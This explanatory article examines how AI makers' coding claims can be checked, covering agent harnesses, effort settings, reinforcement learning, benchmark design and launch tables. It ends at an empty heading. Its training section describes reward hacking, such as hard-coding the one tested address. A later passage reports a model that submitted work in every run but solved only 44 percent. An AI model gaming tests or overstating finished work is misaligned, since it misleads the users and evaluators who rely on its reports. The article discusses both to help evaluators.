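# Claims of elite coding ability in frontier AI models: how to check them and how to test the models safely

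## What a coding model is and how it is built

A coding model is a large language model that writes and changes computer programs. A company trains it on a large body of text, including source code, until it can predict well what comes next. The model then writes its answers one small piece of text (a *token*) at a time. Because source code is text, the same model can draft a letter or a payroll program. Since 2021, such models have progressed from finishing a programmer's half-written function to carrying out whole programming tasks, and AI companies now launch their leading models with claims about how well they code.

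Checking a claim of elite coding ability requires knowing what the company measured, which is seldom the model alone. The tools the model was given, the setting it ran at and the tasks chosen for the test can each affect the score.

### One bug fix from start to finish

Suppose a customer registered at a web shop as ann@example.org and, because of a bug, cannot log in when she types Ann@example.org, with a capital A. Someone writes a description of the bug, which programmers call an *issue*, and a developer gives it to a *coding agent*. A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called a *harness* or *scaffold*, that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps.

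Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how one harness, OpenAI's Codex CLI, works. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and finally the developer's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to search the files for the word "login". The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

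For the web shop, the model might request a search and then the file that handles logins, where the code compares the typed address with the stored one letter by letter. It has the harness run the project's existing tests, which are small programs that check whether the rest of the code works. They all pass, because in each one the customer types the address exactly as registered. The model then writes a test in which the capitals differ, and it fails, which confirms the bug. The model edits the login code to turn the typed address into lower case. The new test now passes, but an old one fails because a customer who registered as Bob@example.org can no longer log in. The model changes the code to put both addresses into lower case before comparing them, reruns the tests, fixes a problem reported by the linter (a program that checks code for style and simple mistakes) and submits the change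 with a short message. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence for a bug in a login module, and puts the number of cycles at dozens for some requests.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Codex resends the full history each time. The prompt grows with every step, and a long job can fill the *context window*, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can handle in one call. Once the history passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute and continues from there. The harness's design therefore partly determines whether the exact wording of the issue still reaches the model at step 200.

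### Model and harness

Companies now treat the harness as a product in its own right. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, set up a Harness team in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026). On 31 October the team released a prototype that monitors developers' group chats and suggests fixes without being asked. The novelty seems to be in the software around the model.

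A coding score reflects both the model and its harness. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) complains that people evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. She reviewed 164 scholarly works and a good deal of practitioner material (of uneven strength, as she says) and found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere, for instance in file retrieval or in the handling of the agent's saved state. Codex comes with separate standing instructions for particular models, so a model may well do worse in a harness tuned for its rival.

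A model's name can cover more than one model. Anthropic's flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, has safeguards that pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. When OpenAI compared its new flagship with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it left out nine tasks on which another model had replaced Fable 5.2, as the Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported in *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

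### Effort levels

An *effort level* is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses on a task. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The setting affects everything the model writes, including its reasoning before an answer and its tool calls. At lower effort, the model makes fewer tool calls. On the web-shop bug, it might skip the second run of the tests and leave Bob unable to log in. Anthropic warns that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, when working from a long agent prompt at low effort, is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early.

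Running a model at higher effort costs more, sometimes much more. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gave OpenAI's new models his usual small test, writing code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. On GPT-6.2 Astra the drawing cost about 12 cents at high effort, 18 at xhigh and 89 at max, roughly a fivefold jump between the top two settings. The most expensive drawing had the most detail, but one drawing per setting is too few to judge quality. The older GPT-6 Astra cost only 63 cents at max, although OpenAI charged more per token for it, so the price per token is a poor guide to what a job will cost.

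Effort levels matter when reading launch tables. Anthropic advises users of Fable 5.2 to start at high, which already gives most of the gain, and to keep max for measuring the model's ceiling and for rare tasks where time and cost don't matter. But the scores on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, come from each model's highest available effort unless a note gives another level. For one coding test, the notes list xhigh for Fable 5.2 and medium for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A buyer who follows Anthropic's advice may get slightly weaker performance than advertised, for much less money.

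Using each model's default setting doesn't make a comparison fair either. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium by default, while earlier Opus models run at high. The same label can also mean different amounts of work on two models from the same company.

### Why programming suits training by trial and error

Developers first train the model to predict text, then add a second stage called *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, each attempt earns a score (the *reward*), and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In most fields, scoring limits this training because a person has to judge each essay or legal brief, which is slow, and judges disagree. But a computer can score code by running tests on it. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, so a company can score as many attempts as its machines can handle.

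In one training step on the web-shop bug, the developers might supply the shop's code from before the fix, the text of the issue, and tests that pass only if the login works. The model makes eight attempts, each on its own copy of the code. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Suppose two of the eight pass, so the average reward is 0.25. One common scheme subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, which gives +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. Researchers call this difference the *advantage*. The software adjusts the model's internal weights so that the choices in the passing attempts become slightly more probable and those in the failing attempts slightly less. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing, so trainers want tasks that the model solves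 only some of the time.

Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, describe this kind of training at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. They ran each candidate task through automated execution tests, threw out tasks the model would learn little from, and hardened the rest against *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by exploiting the scoring or the environment instead of doing the task. In the web shop, an agent could add a line of code that lets in the one address the test uses. The test would pass, but the login would stay broken for everyone else, and training would make the agent more likely to repeat the trick.

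They also work through how a failed attempt changes the model's choice of a single token. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ of 60, 39 and 1 percent, and the model picks the third and the attempt fails. The software changes the three raw scores behind those probabilities in proportion to $\hat{A}\,(-p_1,\; -p_2,\; p_1+p_2)$, where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, here negative. The third score drops and the other two rise, the first by more than the second because it was already more probable. With an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1 (far bigger than a real one), the probabilities become roughly 65, 34 and 0.2 percent. The first token's lead over the second has grown, although the attempt gave no evidence about either. After enough such steps, a strong model stops trying alternatives, and the reward can level off within a few hundred steps. As part of its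 remedy, Cognition barred the model from selecting the least probable tokens during training.

Pan and colleagues started with Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. They still report large further gains, and take this as evidence against the idea that such training soon stops helping. One of their three tests is Cognition's own, but the gains also appear on the other two.

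### What a passing test leaves out

The earlier fix, which puts both addresses into lower case, can cause a new problem. The old code allowed one customer to register as Ann@example.org and another as ann@example.org. The new code treats these as the same address, so one customer may be locked out or end up in the other's account. The issue didn't include this case and no test covers it, so the reward is still 1. Jarmak opens her book with a similar scene, in which a reviewer is looking at a tidy change that has passed its tests, but nothing on record shows whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered.

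Readability doesn't affect the reward either. A clear two-line change and a tangled two-hundred-line change earn the same reward if both pass the tests, even though someone will have to maintain the code. Developers can add other terms to the reward, as Cognition did with a length penalty to keep the model's output concise. Some evaluations also cover more than passing tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, as a test of whether a model can solve difficult tasks while meeting the standards of a high-quality production codebase. This is closer to what an employer wants, but someone has to set the standards, and style is harder to check automatically than whether a login works.

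A reward based only on the finished code does not discourage an agent from asking its user questions the user cannot answer. Willison quotes the developer Theo Browne, who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to build a new level for a video game. After two hours, the agent stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files one of its own helper processes should write to, a question Browne had no basis for answering. It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI's training had this gap.

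### Why a coding test has to run the code somewhere

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, used to compare models. Coding benchmarks work much like the training step above. The agent gets an issue and works on it, then the evaluators run tests on what it submits. These are often *hidden tests*, automatic checks that the model can't see and that decide whether its code is accepted. If the agent could see them, it could write code that does nothing except pass them. Evaluators also can't rely on the agent's own report that it has finished. Across the 1,750 runs on 50 tasks that Jarmak discusses, one of the four models submitted work in every run but solved the task in 44 percent of them.

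Code has to be run to check that it works. Two correct fixes may have no lines in common, so comparing a fix with a reference answer would reject correct work, and one wrong character can break a program that looks fine. The agent also needs to run commands while it works, as it did in the web shop. A real computer therefore carries out commands that no person has looked at first.

Evaluators use a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Sandboxes vary in how much they isolate. Bolin points out that in Codex, the sandbox covers only the harness's own tool for running commands. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so an agent whose commands run in a sandbox may still have a tool that can act outside it.

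### From Codex to the general flagships

OpenAI's first Codex, in 2021, was a version of its language model GPT-3 trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from 54 million public repositories. It was the original model behind GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. A programmer typed a comment describing a function, Codex proposed the code, and the programmer ran it to see whether it worked. Codex solved about 37 percent of the problems in OpenAI's own evaluation.

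The name Codex has since caused some confusion because OpenAI reused it for a coding agent in May 2025 and also as a suffix for models specialised for that agent. GPT-5.2-Codex built on both the general GPT-5.2 and the earlier specialist GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex is its most advanced agentic coding model yet*. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI called it its first model that was instrumental in creating itself.

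By the autumn, companies had shifted their coding claims to general models. OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls that model the best to date for software engineering and also includes praise for its legal work. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 for coding, finance and the sciences. Google's competing models are the Gemini 4 family, and Mynavi News treats Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the two models that had put pressure on GPT-6 Astra.

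Some firms still train models mainly for code. Microsoft announced MAI Code 2 on the same day as OpenAI's launch, as The Korea Times reported in *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (2026). Cognition has SWE-1.7, Moonshot AI has Kimi K2.7 Code, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, has Composer 2.5. Microsoft claims that MAI Code 2 almost matches its rivals at a fraction of the cost, and Cognition makes much the same claim for its model. It isn't clear how long this niche will last, since general models are getting cheaper too. On FrontierCode 2.0, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task.

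## What the makers claim and what each claim rests on

On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "the best model for software engineering to date". Nobody can check this claim as written, because it names no test, rival or scoring method. A checkable version would give the exact model, the settings it ran at, the tasks, who or what graded the work, the rivals in the comparison and the date. Most of these details are on the launch page, often in the footnotes. Any missing detail is also worth recording, because the model's whole lead may depend on it.

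Companies support claims of elite coding ability by pointing to a lead on a benchmark, a win over people in an exam or contest, one impressive thing the model built, or a customer's account of using it. The same questions apply to all four kinds of evidence, though a customer's account usually leaves more of them unanswered than a benchmark table does.

### One claim, worked through

OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra rests on results from running the model in its research environment or through its API. The company warns that these results may differ slightly from what a ChatGPT user gets.

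OpenAI reports the highest score each model reached at any effort level. On FrontierCode, it also gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid needless test files and unrelated cleanup, follow the project's conventions, and aim for clean, *mergeable* code, meaning code that a project's maintainers would accept. OpenAI says that this instruction resembles part of Astra's normal instructions in Codex and that nobody tuned it for the test. The setup seems to fairly reflect how customers use the model, but the instruction covers much the same qualities that FrontierCode grades, and the footnote mentions only Astra as receiving it.

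The tasks come from six rows of OpenAI's coding table. In the version below, the rival in each row is the highest-scoring model from another company.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival listed | Astra's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8 | +2.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.8 | +0.3 |
| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | 63.9 | Claude Fable 5.1, 57.8 | +6.1 |
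| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | Claude Fable 5, 64.9 | −0.4 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | Claude Fable 5, 53.5 | −0.2 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | Claude Opus 5, 68.1 | −1.1 |

Astra's biggest lead is on a test that OpenAI wrote, ran and graded. Astra leads on two of the other five tests, which all come from outside OpenAI.

The comparison with rivals is incomplete. Claude Fable 5.1, the newest Claude model in the table, has no score on the Coding Agent Index. Vellum, a software vendor, pointed out that the table omits Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, although Meta had reported 75.4 percent for it on DeepSWE earlier the same week. That score would have put Meta ahead of Astra. Vellum's copy of OpenAI's Terminal-Bench row differs slightly from the one on OpenAI's page (42.0 instead of 44.5 for Claude Fable 5, for instance), so it is safer to quote scores from the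 maker's own table.

The figures date from early September 2026, and The Next Web (2026) was already discussing them on 4 September. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes as nearly matching Astra on agentic coding at a fifth of the price per token.

The checkable claim is that in early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored highest on three of six coding tests, one of them OpenAI's own, and trailed a Claude model by about a point or less on the other three. OpenAI reported these results, with each model run at its best effort level.

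OpenAI could reasonably argue that Astra is still the best. No other model in the table leads in more than two rows, and Astra's losses are tiny. It also improved greatly on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.3 percent on Terminal-Bench. But most of the evidence that Astra beats its nearest rival, Claude Opus 5, comes from that one benchmark. Averaged over the other four outside tests, both models score 64.7, though this is a crude comparison because the tests use different scales. Someone who didn't care about the kind of work in Terminal-Bench had little reason in September to prefer one over the other.

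### Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Online Tech Tips' *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Anthropic claims that the model "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences", and Anthropic's table supports the coding half of that claim better than OpenAI's table supported its own claim. On FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.2 scores 69.9 percent, against 65.5 for GPT-6 Astra, 62.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 61.2 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On FrontierCode 2.0, it scores 49.1, and the best model from another company is again GPT-6 Astra, at 42.8.

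Anthropic marks a robotics result as run internally but attaches no such note to the coding rows, which suggests that the coding figures came from elsewhere but doesn't establish it. Readers can check the FrontierSWE figures against the benchmark's public leaderboard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, every model works at maximum effort in the benchmark's own harness, with up to 20 hours per task and five runs of each of the 34 tasks. If Anthropic's numbers match the leaderboard, all the models worked under the same conditions, and a lead of 4.4 points means more than a similar lead in a table that one competitor compiled alone.

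FrontierCode belongs to Cognition, which is also a customer of Anthropic. This is less worrying than it sounds. Cognition's coding agent Devin runs on OpenAI's models as well, so the company has little to gain from favouring one supplier. Its staff also seem to have treated a surprising score properly. When Fable 5 reached about 30 percent on the benchmark's hardest subset, where the previous Opus model had managed around 10, the team's reaction was to ask whether there was a bug, as Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* recounts. They accepted the number after their own daily use of the model agreed with it. (That account does come from Anthropic's marketing.)

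Anthropic's table leaves out the newest rival available. It includes GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Sol, which had come out on 29 September (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*). The omission is defensible because Sol is a cheaper model that OpenAI ranks just below Astra, its flagship. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, Sol scores 58.2 percent on the public leaderboard, slightly above the 57.9 percent that OpenAI reported for Astra.

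The table could not have included GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched eight days later. OpenAI then claimed that Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, but that is a test of professional work, so the result doesn't settle which model codes better. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra ran at xhigh and Fable 5.2 at max, and the leaderboard, not OpenAI, dropped from Fable 5.2's score the nine tasks (of 122) that a fallback model had handled. Anthropic's claim may well have been true on 9 November and false by the end of the month.

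A company also chooses which tests go on its launch chart. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi went through the results Anthropic reported but left off the chart. Several come from coding tests, and on these Fable 5.2 compares less favorably with Opus 5.5, the cheaper model Anthropic recommends for most everyday work.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | On the launch chart? |
|---|---|---|---|
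| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9 | 62.3 | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | Yes |
| CursorBench 4.0 | 60 | 58 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.6 | 66.4 | No |
| ProgramBench | 85.6 | 91.2 | No |

Fable 5.2 also scored 74.3 percent on DeepSWE v1.1, practically the same as GPT-6 Astra two months earlier and below the score Meta had reported for Muse Spark 1.3.

Anthropic didn't hide any of this, and it may have had an innocent reason for leaving those rows out. It sells Fable 5.2 for the longest and hardest jobs, which FrontierSWE tests, and a benchmark on which the older model already scores 91 percent leaves little room for improvement. But that explains a small gain better than a drop of more than five points. The table supports the claim that Fable 5.2 is the best of the listed models on very long programming tasks. Fable 5.2 doesn't lead in one of the omitted rows, so the results don't support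 the broader claim that it is best at coding.

### Exams and contests against people

Companies also give their models tests written for humans, because benchmark scores don't show how a model compares with the people an employer might hire. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had done better than any previous applicant on the take-home exam for its performance engineers, who make programs run faster. More than a thousand people had taken the exam, which had a two-hour limit. Applicants speed up a program for a simulated chip and are scored on how many clock cycles it then needs, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's judgment.

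This is about as good as a comparison with people gets. The job candidates had reason to try hard, and they faced the same task and time limit as the model. Anthropic designed the exam to pick good engineers, so it had good reason to make the exam informative.

However, Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that it had let the model make many attempts in parallel and had software choose among them. Without this, working in Anthropic's ordinary coding harness with no time limit, Opus 4.5 only matched the best applicant. According to the cycle counts Anthropic published with the exam in January 2026, Opus 4.5 got the program down to 1,579 cycles after two hours with the extra computation. In a casual session it reached 1,790, roughly level with the best human result in two hours. The extra computation therefore cut the count by about 12 percent, which accounts for the model's entire lead over the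 best human.

The comparison may be unfair, since an applicant gets only one attempt. The human equivalent would be a room full of applicants who hand in only the group's best answer. But a customer who wants a faster program won't care how many attempts the model made if the bill is acceptable. Choosing the best attempt was easy here because a computer can count cycles. No program can pick the best of fifty designs for a payment system that colleagues can maintain, so the model's advantage shrinks on that kind of work.

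Anthropic pointed out that the exam doesn't measure collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop over years, and reported that people with unlimited time still beat the model. Perhaps more telling than the record is that Anthropic later had to replace the exam, because the results no longer distinguished strong applicants from those who had handed in Claude's work.

Programming contests have an outside judge, which the hiring exam lacked. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours. A solution counts only if it passes every hidden test within the time and memory limits, and each rejected attempt adds 20 minutes to the team's time if the team later solves that problem. The 2025 finals had twelve problems, and the best student team solved eleven. In a separate track for AI systems,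 with the same problems and five-hour limit, OpenAI's entry solved all twelve and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten.

The makers can say that the problems were new, so no model had been trained on them, and that the judging was strict and outside their control. But OpenAI's entry used two models. GPT-5 produced eleven of the accepted answers, and an experimental model that customers couldn't buy solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission. The students shared one keyboard, while the AI entries seem to have had no similar limit on computing power.

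The kind of contest also matters. Two months earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had won the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, with OpenAI's entry in second place. Contestants had ten hours to work on a problem with no perfect answer.

Contests leave out much of what programmers do at work. An ICPC problem comes with a complete description, and the solution is a short program written from scratch that nobody will read again. In the web shop with the login bug, the hard part was noticing that two customers might already have addresses that differ only in their capitals. A contest problem would have spelled out what to do about them. A perfect contest score also leaves no room to show progress, and companies have moved away from contests in their tables. Neither OpenAI's coding rows for GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's for Fable 5.2 include one.

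### An operating system in eight days

For the launch of Fable 5.2, one Anthropic engineer asked the model to design a prototype operating system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model started with an empty folder and coordinated over 1,000 *subagents*, copies of a model that each take on part of the job. They wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own core, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

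A single success can show something that a benchmark can't. This demonstration lasted eight days, or 192 hours, which is nearly ten times the limit for a FrontierSWE task, and no launch table covers work of that length. An operating system is also hard to fake, because the machine won't start if the core and the disk driver exchange data in incompatible ways, however tidy the code looks. Before this demonstration, someone could reasonably have doubted that a thousand agents could produce parts that fit together.

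Anthropic's account, as the press relayed it, omits the number of attempts, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Suppose the model succeeds at such a project one time in ten. A company that tries ten times then has a 65 percent chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$). A video of that success would look the same as if the model succeeded every time, but a customer who tried once would probably get nothing that worked.

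It's also unclear how much help the model got. One engineer set the task, but the account doesn't rule out that the engineer stepped in during the eight days, restarted stuck agents or narrowed the goal when something failed. Anthropic did credit outside help on another demonstration, in which Fable 5.2 designed three electronic devices. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that a firm called Diode provided manufacturing support for the designs. The model's training was a less visible form of help. The folder was empty, but the model had very likely read the source code of several small operating systems, since many are public.

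The subagents reviewed each other's code. Booting on a laptop is a real check that a person could see, but it doesn't show whether files survive a power cut or whether the login screen keeps anyone out. Anthropic fairly calls the system a prototype, and the evidence doesn't support taking "working" to mean more than that. Publishing the code would let outsiders test these things, and publishing the full record of the run would also answer the questions about attempts and help.

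If 1,000 subagents each wrote 50 tokens a second without a break for eight days, they would produce about 35 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $1.4 million at Fable 5.2's list price for output. The actual cost could be far lower, since agents spend much of their time waiting for tests to finish, but even $140,000, a tenth of that estimate, would be more than most teams would spend on an experiment.

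In a smaller demonstration from the same launch, Fable 5.2 helped rewrite a software service from Python into Rust, and the new version started about 26 times faster. This result is easier to judge because start-up time is easy to measure and the old version provides an actual baseline. But Rust programs usually start faster than Python ones, so some of the gain would probably have come with any competent Rust rewrite. It also matters whether the new service still does everything the old one did.

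### Stripe's migration and other customer reports

The weakest customer reports are quotations. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* takes its title from a Shopify engineer's praise for Fable 5.2. He may be sincere, but the model's maker picks which customers to quote, and the praise doesn't rank one model against another. Silas Alberti of Cognition, for instance, praises Fable 5 in Anthropic's customer story and GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's launch page. The two statements are consistent because he was talking about different months and different tests, but a reader who saw only one page could easily conclude that Cognition had judged that model the best.

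Anthropic relays a more specific claim from the payments company Stripe, which tested Fable 5 early. The model reportedly carried out a migration across a 50-million-line Ruby codebase in a day, when the work would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. A migration replaces one way of doing something with another wherever it occurs in the code.

In its favour, this was real work at a company that loses money when its code breaks, and few benchmarks come close to a codebase of that size. Stripe gives the same figure in an engineering article unrelated to selling Claude, and says the codebase has roughly 1.2 million test units. Running them one after another would take four months, but Stripe spreads them over many machines and gets results within minutes. With that many tests, a careless change has a good chance of failing at least one of them.

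Anthropic gives the size of the codebase but not of the change, which could have been two thousand lines or two million. Anthropic's earlier *Customer story* was more specific, reporting a 10,000-line migration at Stripe in four days. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the single day in the Fable 5 account included human review, whether the new code passed all the tests, or whether Stripe put it into use.

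The two-month figure for a human team is an estimate, because no team did the migration by hand. Anthropic doesn't explain the basis for the figure or say how big the team would have been. Four people working for nine weeks would do 36 person-weeks of work, and ten people would do 90. "By hand" may also be the wrong comparison. Engineers who face the same small change in thousands of places usually write a script to make most of the edits, so Stripe saved the time that approach would have taken.

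Such estimates can also be too low. Software projects often run late, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. If Stripe's engineers were as optimistic as most, the model saved more time than Anthropic claims.

That article describes how Jarred Sumner used Fable to rewrite Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from Zig into Rust. He puts the size of the job at 535,496 lines without comments and estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. That estimate is one man's guess, and he isn't neutral, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. But the evidence is better than for Stripe's migration, because Bun's source code is public and anyone can test the Rust version on programs that worked with the old one. Nobody outside Stripe can run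 a similar test on its migration.

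## How the main coding benchmarks work and which to choose

Benchmarks are easier to check than customer reports because outsiders can often rerun them. The meaning of a score depends on where the tasks came from and what counts as solving one. For a long time, the score tables published with new models relied heavily on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Most newer coding benchmarks were designed to fix some weakness in it.

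### One SWE-bench task from issue to score

SWE-bench uses issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. For each issue, it includes the project's code from just before the fix, the fix, and the tests its author submitted with it. The human-written fix is the *gold patch*, the reference solution for the task.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents an issue from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good task. SymPy's `kernS` function reads a formula typed as text. A user gave it `(2*x)/(x-1)` and got an error because the program tried to use a variable, `kern`, that didn't exist yet.

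The function is meant to keep SymPy from multiplying out brackets. It adds a space to the text wherever an opening bracket directly follows a multiplication or minus sign. It then replaces each space with a stand-in name, which it stores in `kern`. Simplified, the code before the fix looks like this:

```python
if " " in s:
    kern = "_"                 # a stand-in name
    s = s.replace(" ", kern)
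hit = kern in s                # is the stand-in in the formula?
```

In `(2*x)/(x-1)`, no bracket directly follows a multiplication or minus sign. The function therefore adds no space and never creates `kern`, and the last line crashes.

An agent could fix the bug by looking for the stand-in only when there is one:

```python
if " " in s:
    kern = "_"
    s = s.replace(" ", kern)
    hit = kern in s
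else:
    hit = False
```

Evaluators then run two groups of hidden tests on the changed code. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. Here, the new test is a single line that requires `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` to equal `2*x/(x-1)`. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed before the fix and must still pass, so they catch fixes that break something else. For example, an agent could stop the crash by always setting `hit` to `False`, but the function would then leave the stand-in name in other formulas, and SymPy's older tests would fail.

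The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes, so a fix that passes all but one test counts the same as no fix. Most evaluators report *pass@1*, the share of single attempts that succeed.

### How OpenAI cut 1,699 tasks to 500

Some SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user reports that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a setting called `copy`. A fix passes the hidden test only if it prints a warning in the exact words the maintainers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

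In 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's designers had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how vague the issue was and one for how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. If any developer gave a 2 or 3 on either scale, the task was removed. If each reviewer wrongly flagged one sound task in ten, this rule would remove 27 percent of the sound tasks ($1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$). OpenAI accepted such losses to be more confident in the tasks that remained.

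The reviewers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. Screening removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, which left about 540. OpenAI chose 500 of these for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour and picking the rest at random. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take over an hour.

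GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, solved 16 percent of the original tasks and 33.2 percent of the Verified ones. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the gain. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer useful for ranking the best models. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9 percent in November 2025, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*, and Agentpedia gives Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5 as 95.0 percent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks contain errors, and later audits were harsher. A model that scores 95 percent may be passing some tests that a correct fix would fail, so a higher score wouldn't clearly show better coding ability.

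### What SWE-bench Pro changed

Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, released a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro*, in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including business applications and developer tools. The reference fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with a few lines in the SymPy example.

Scale had experts rewrite vague issues, so each task comes with a clear problem statement and a list of requirements for what the code should do, but not how to do it. Rewriting the issues kept difficult tasks that OpenAI's reviewers would have thrown out. It also gives the agent more help than developers usually get, since someone has already worked out what the user meant.

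The other big change was meant to reduce *contamination*, a model's exposure in training to the tasks or answers it is later tested on. SWE-bench's answers had been on GitHub for years. Pro has 731 public tasks and 858 that Scale withholds, all from projects with *copyleft* licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Scale expected AI companies to leave such code out of training for legal reasons, but outsiders can't check whether they do. The last 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups, so there is much better reason to think the answers weren't in models' training data.

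*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues) reported a best score of 23.3 percent, by GPT-5, when most leading models scored above 70 percent on Verified. On the private set, which uses startups' code, GPT-5 scored about 8 points lower and Claude Opus 4.1 about 5 points lower than on the public tasks. Scale treats the private set as the more realistic test of whether a model can handle unfamiliar code. The scores could have dropped because the models had memorised public code or because the private code is harder, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

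SWE-Bench Pro stayed hard for less than a year. By June 2026, Fable 5 had reached 80.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 69.2 and GPT-5.5 58.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs the public tasks with a limit of 100 minutes each. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the tasks cover four programming languages, while Verified has only Python. Auditors have since also criticized Pro.

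DeepSWE, on which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported scores in the autumn, has 113 tasks in five languages. Epoch AI explains that its designers wrote the tasks from scratch for active open-source projects instead of taking old issues. According to Harbor, which hosts the tasks, the tests accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever names it uses in the code. Fable 5.2's score of 74.3 percent is therefore less likely to come from memory than a similar score on SWE-bench.

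### Terminal-Bench

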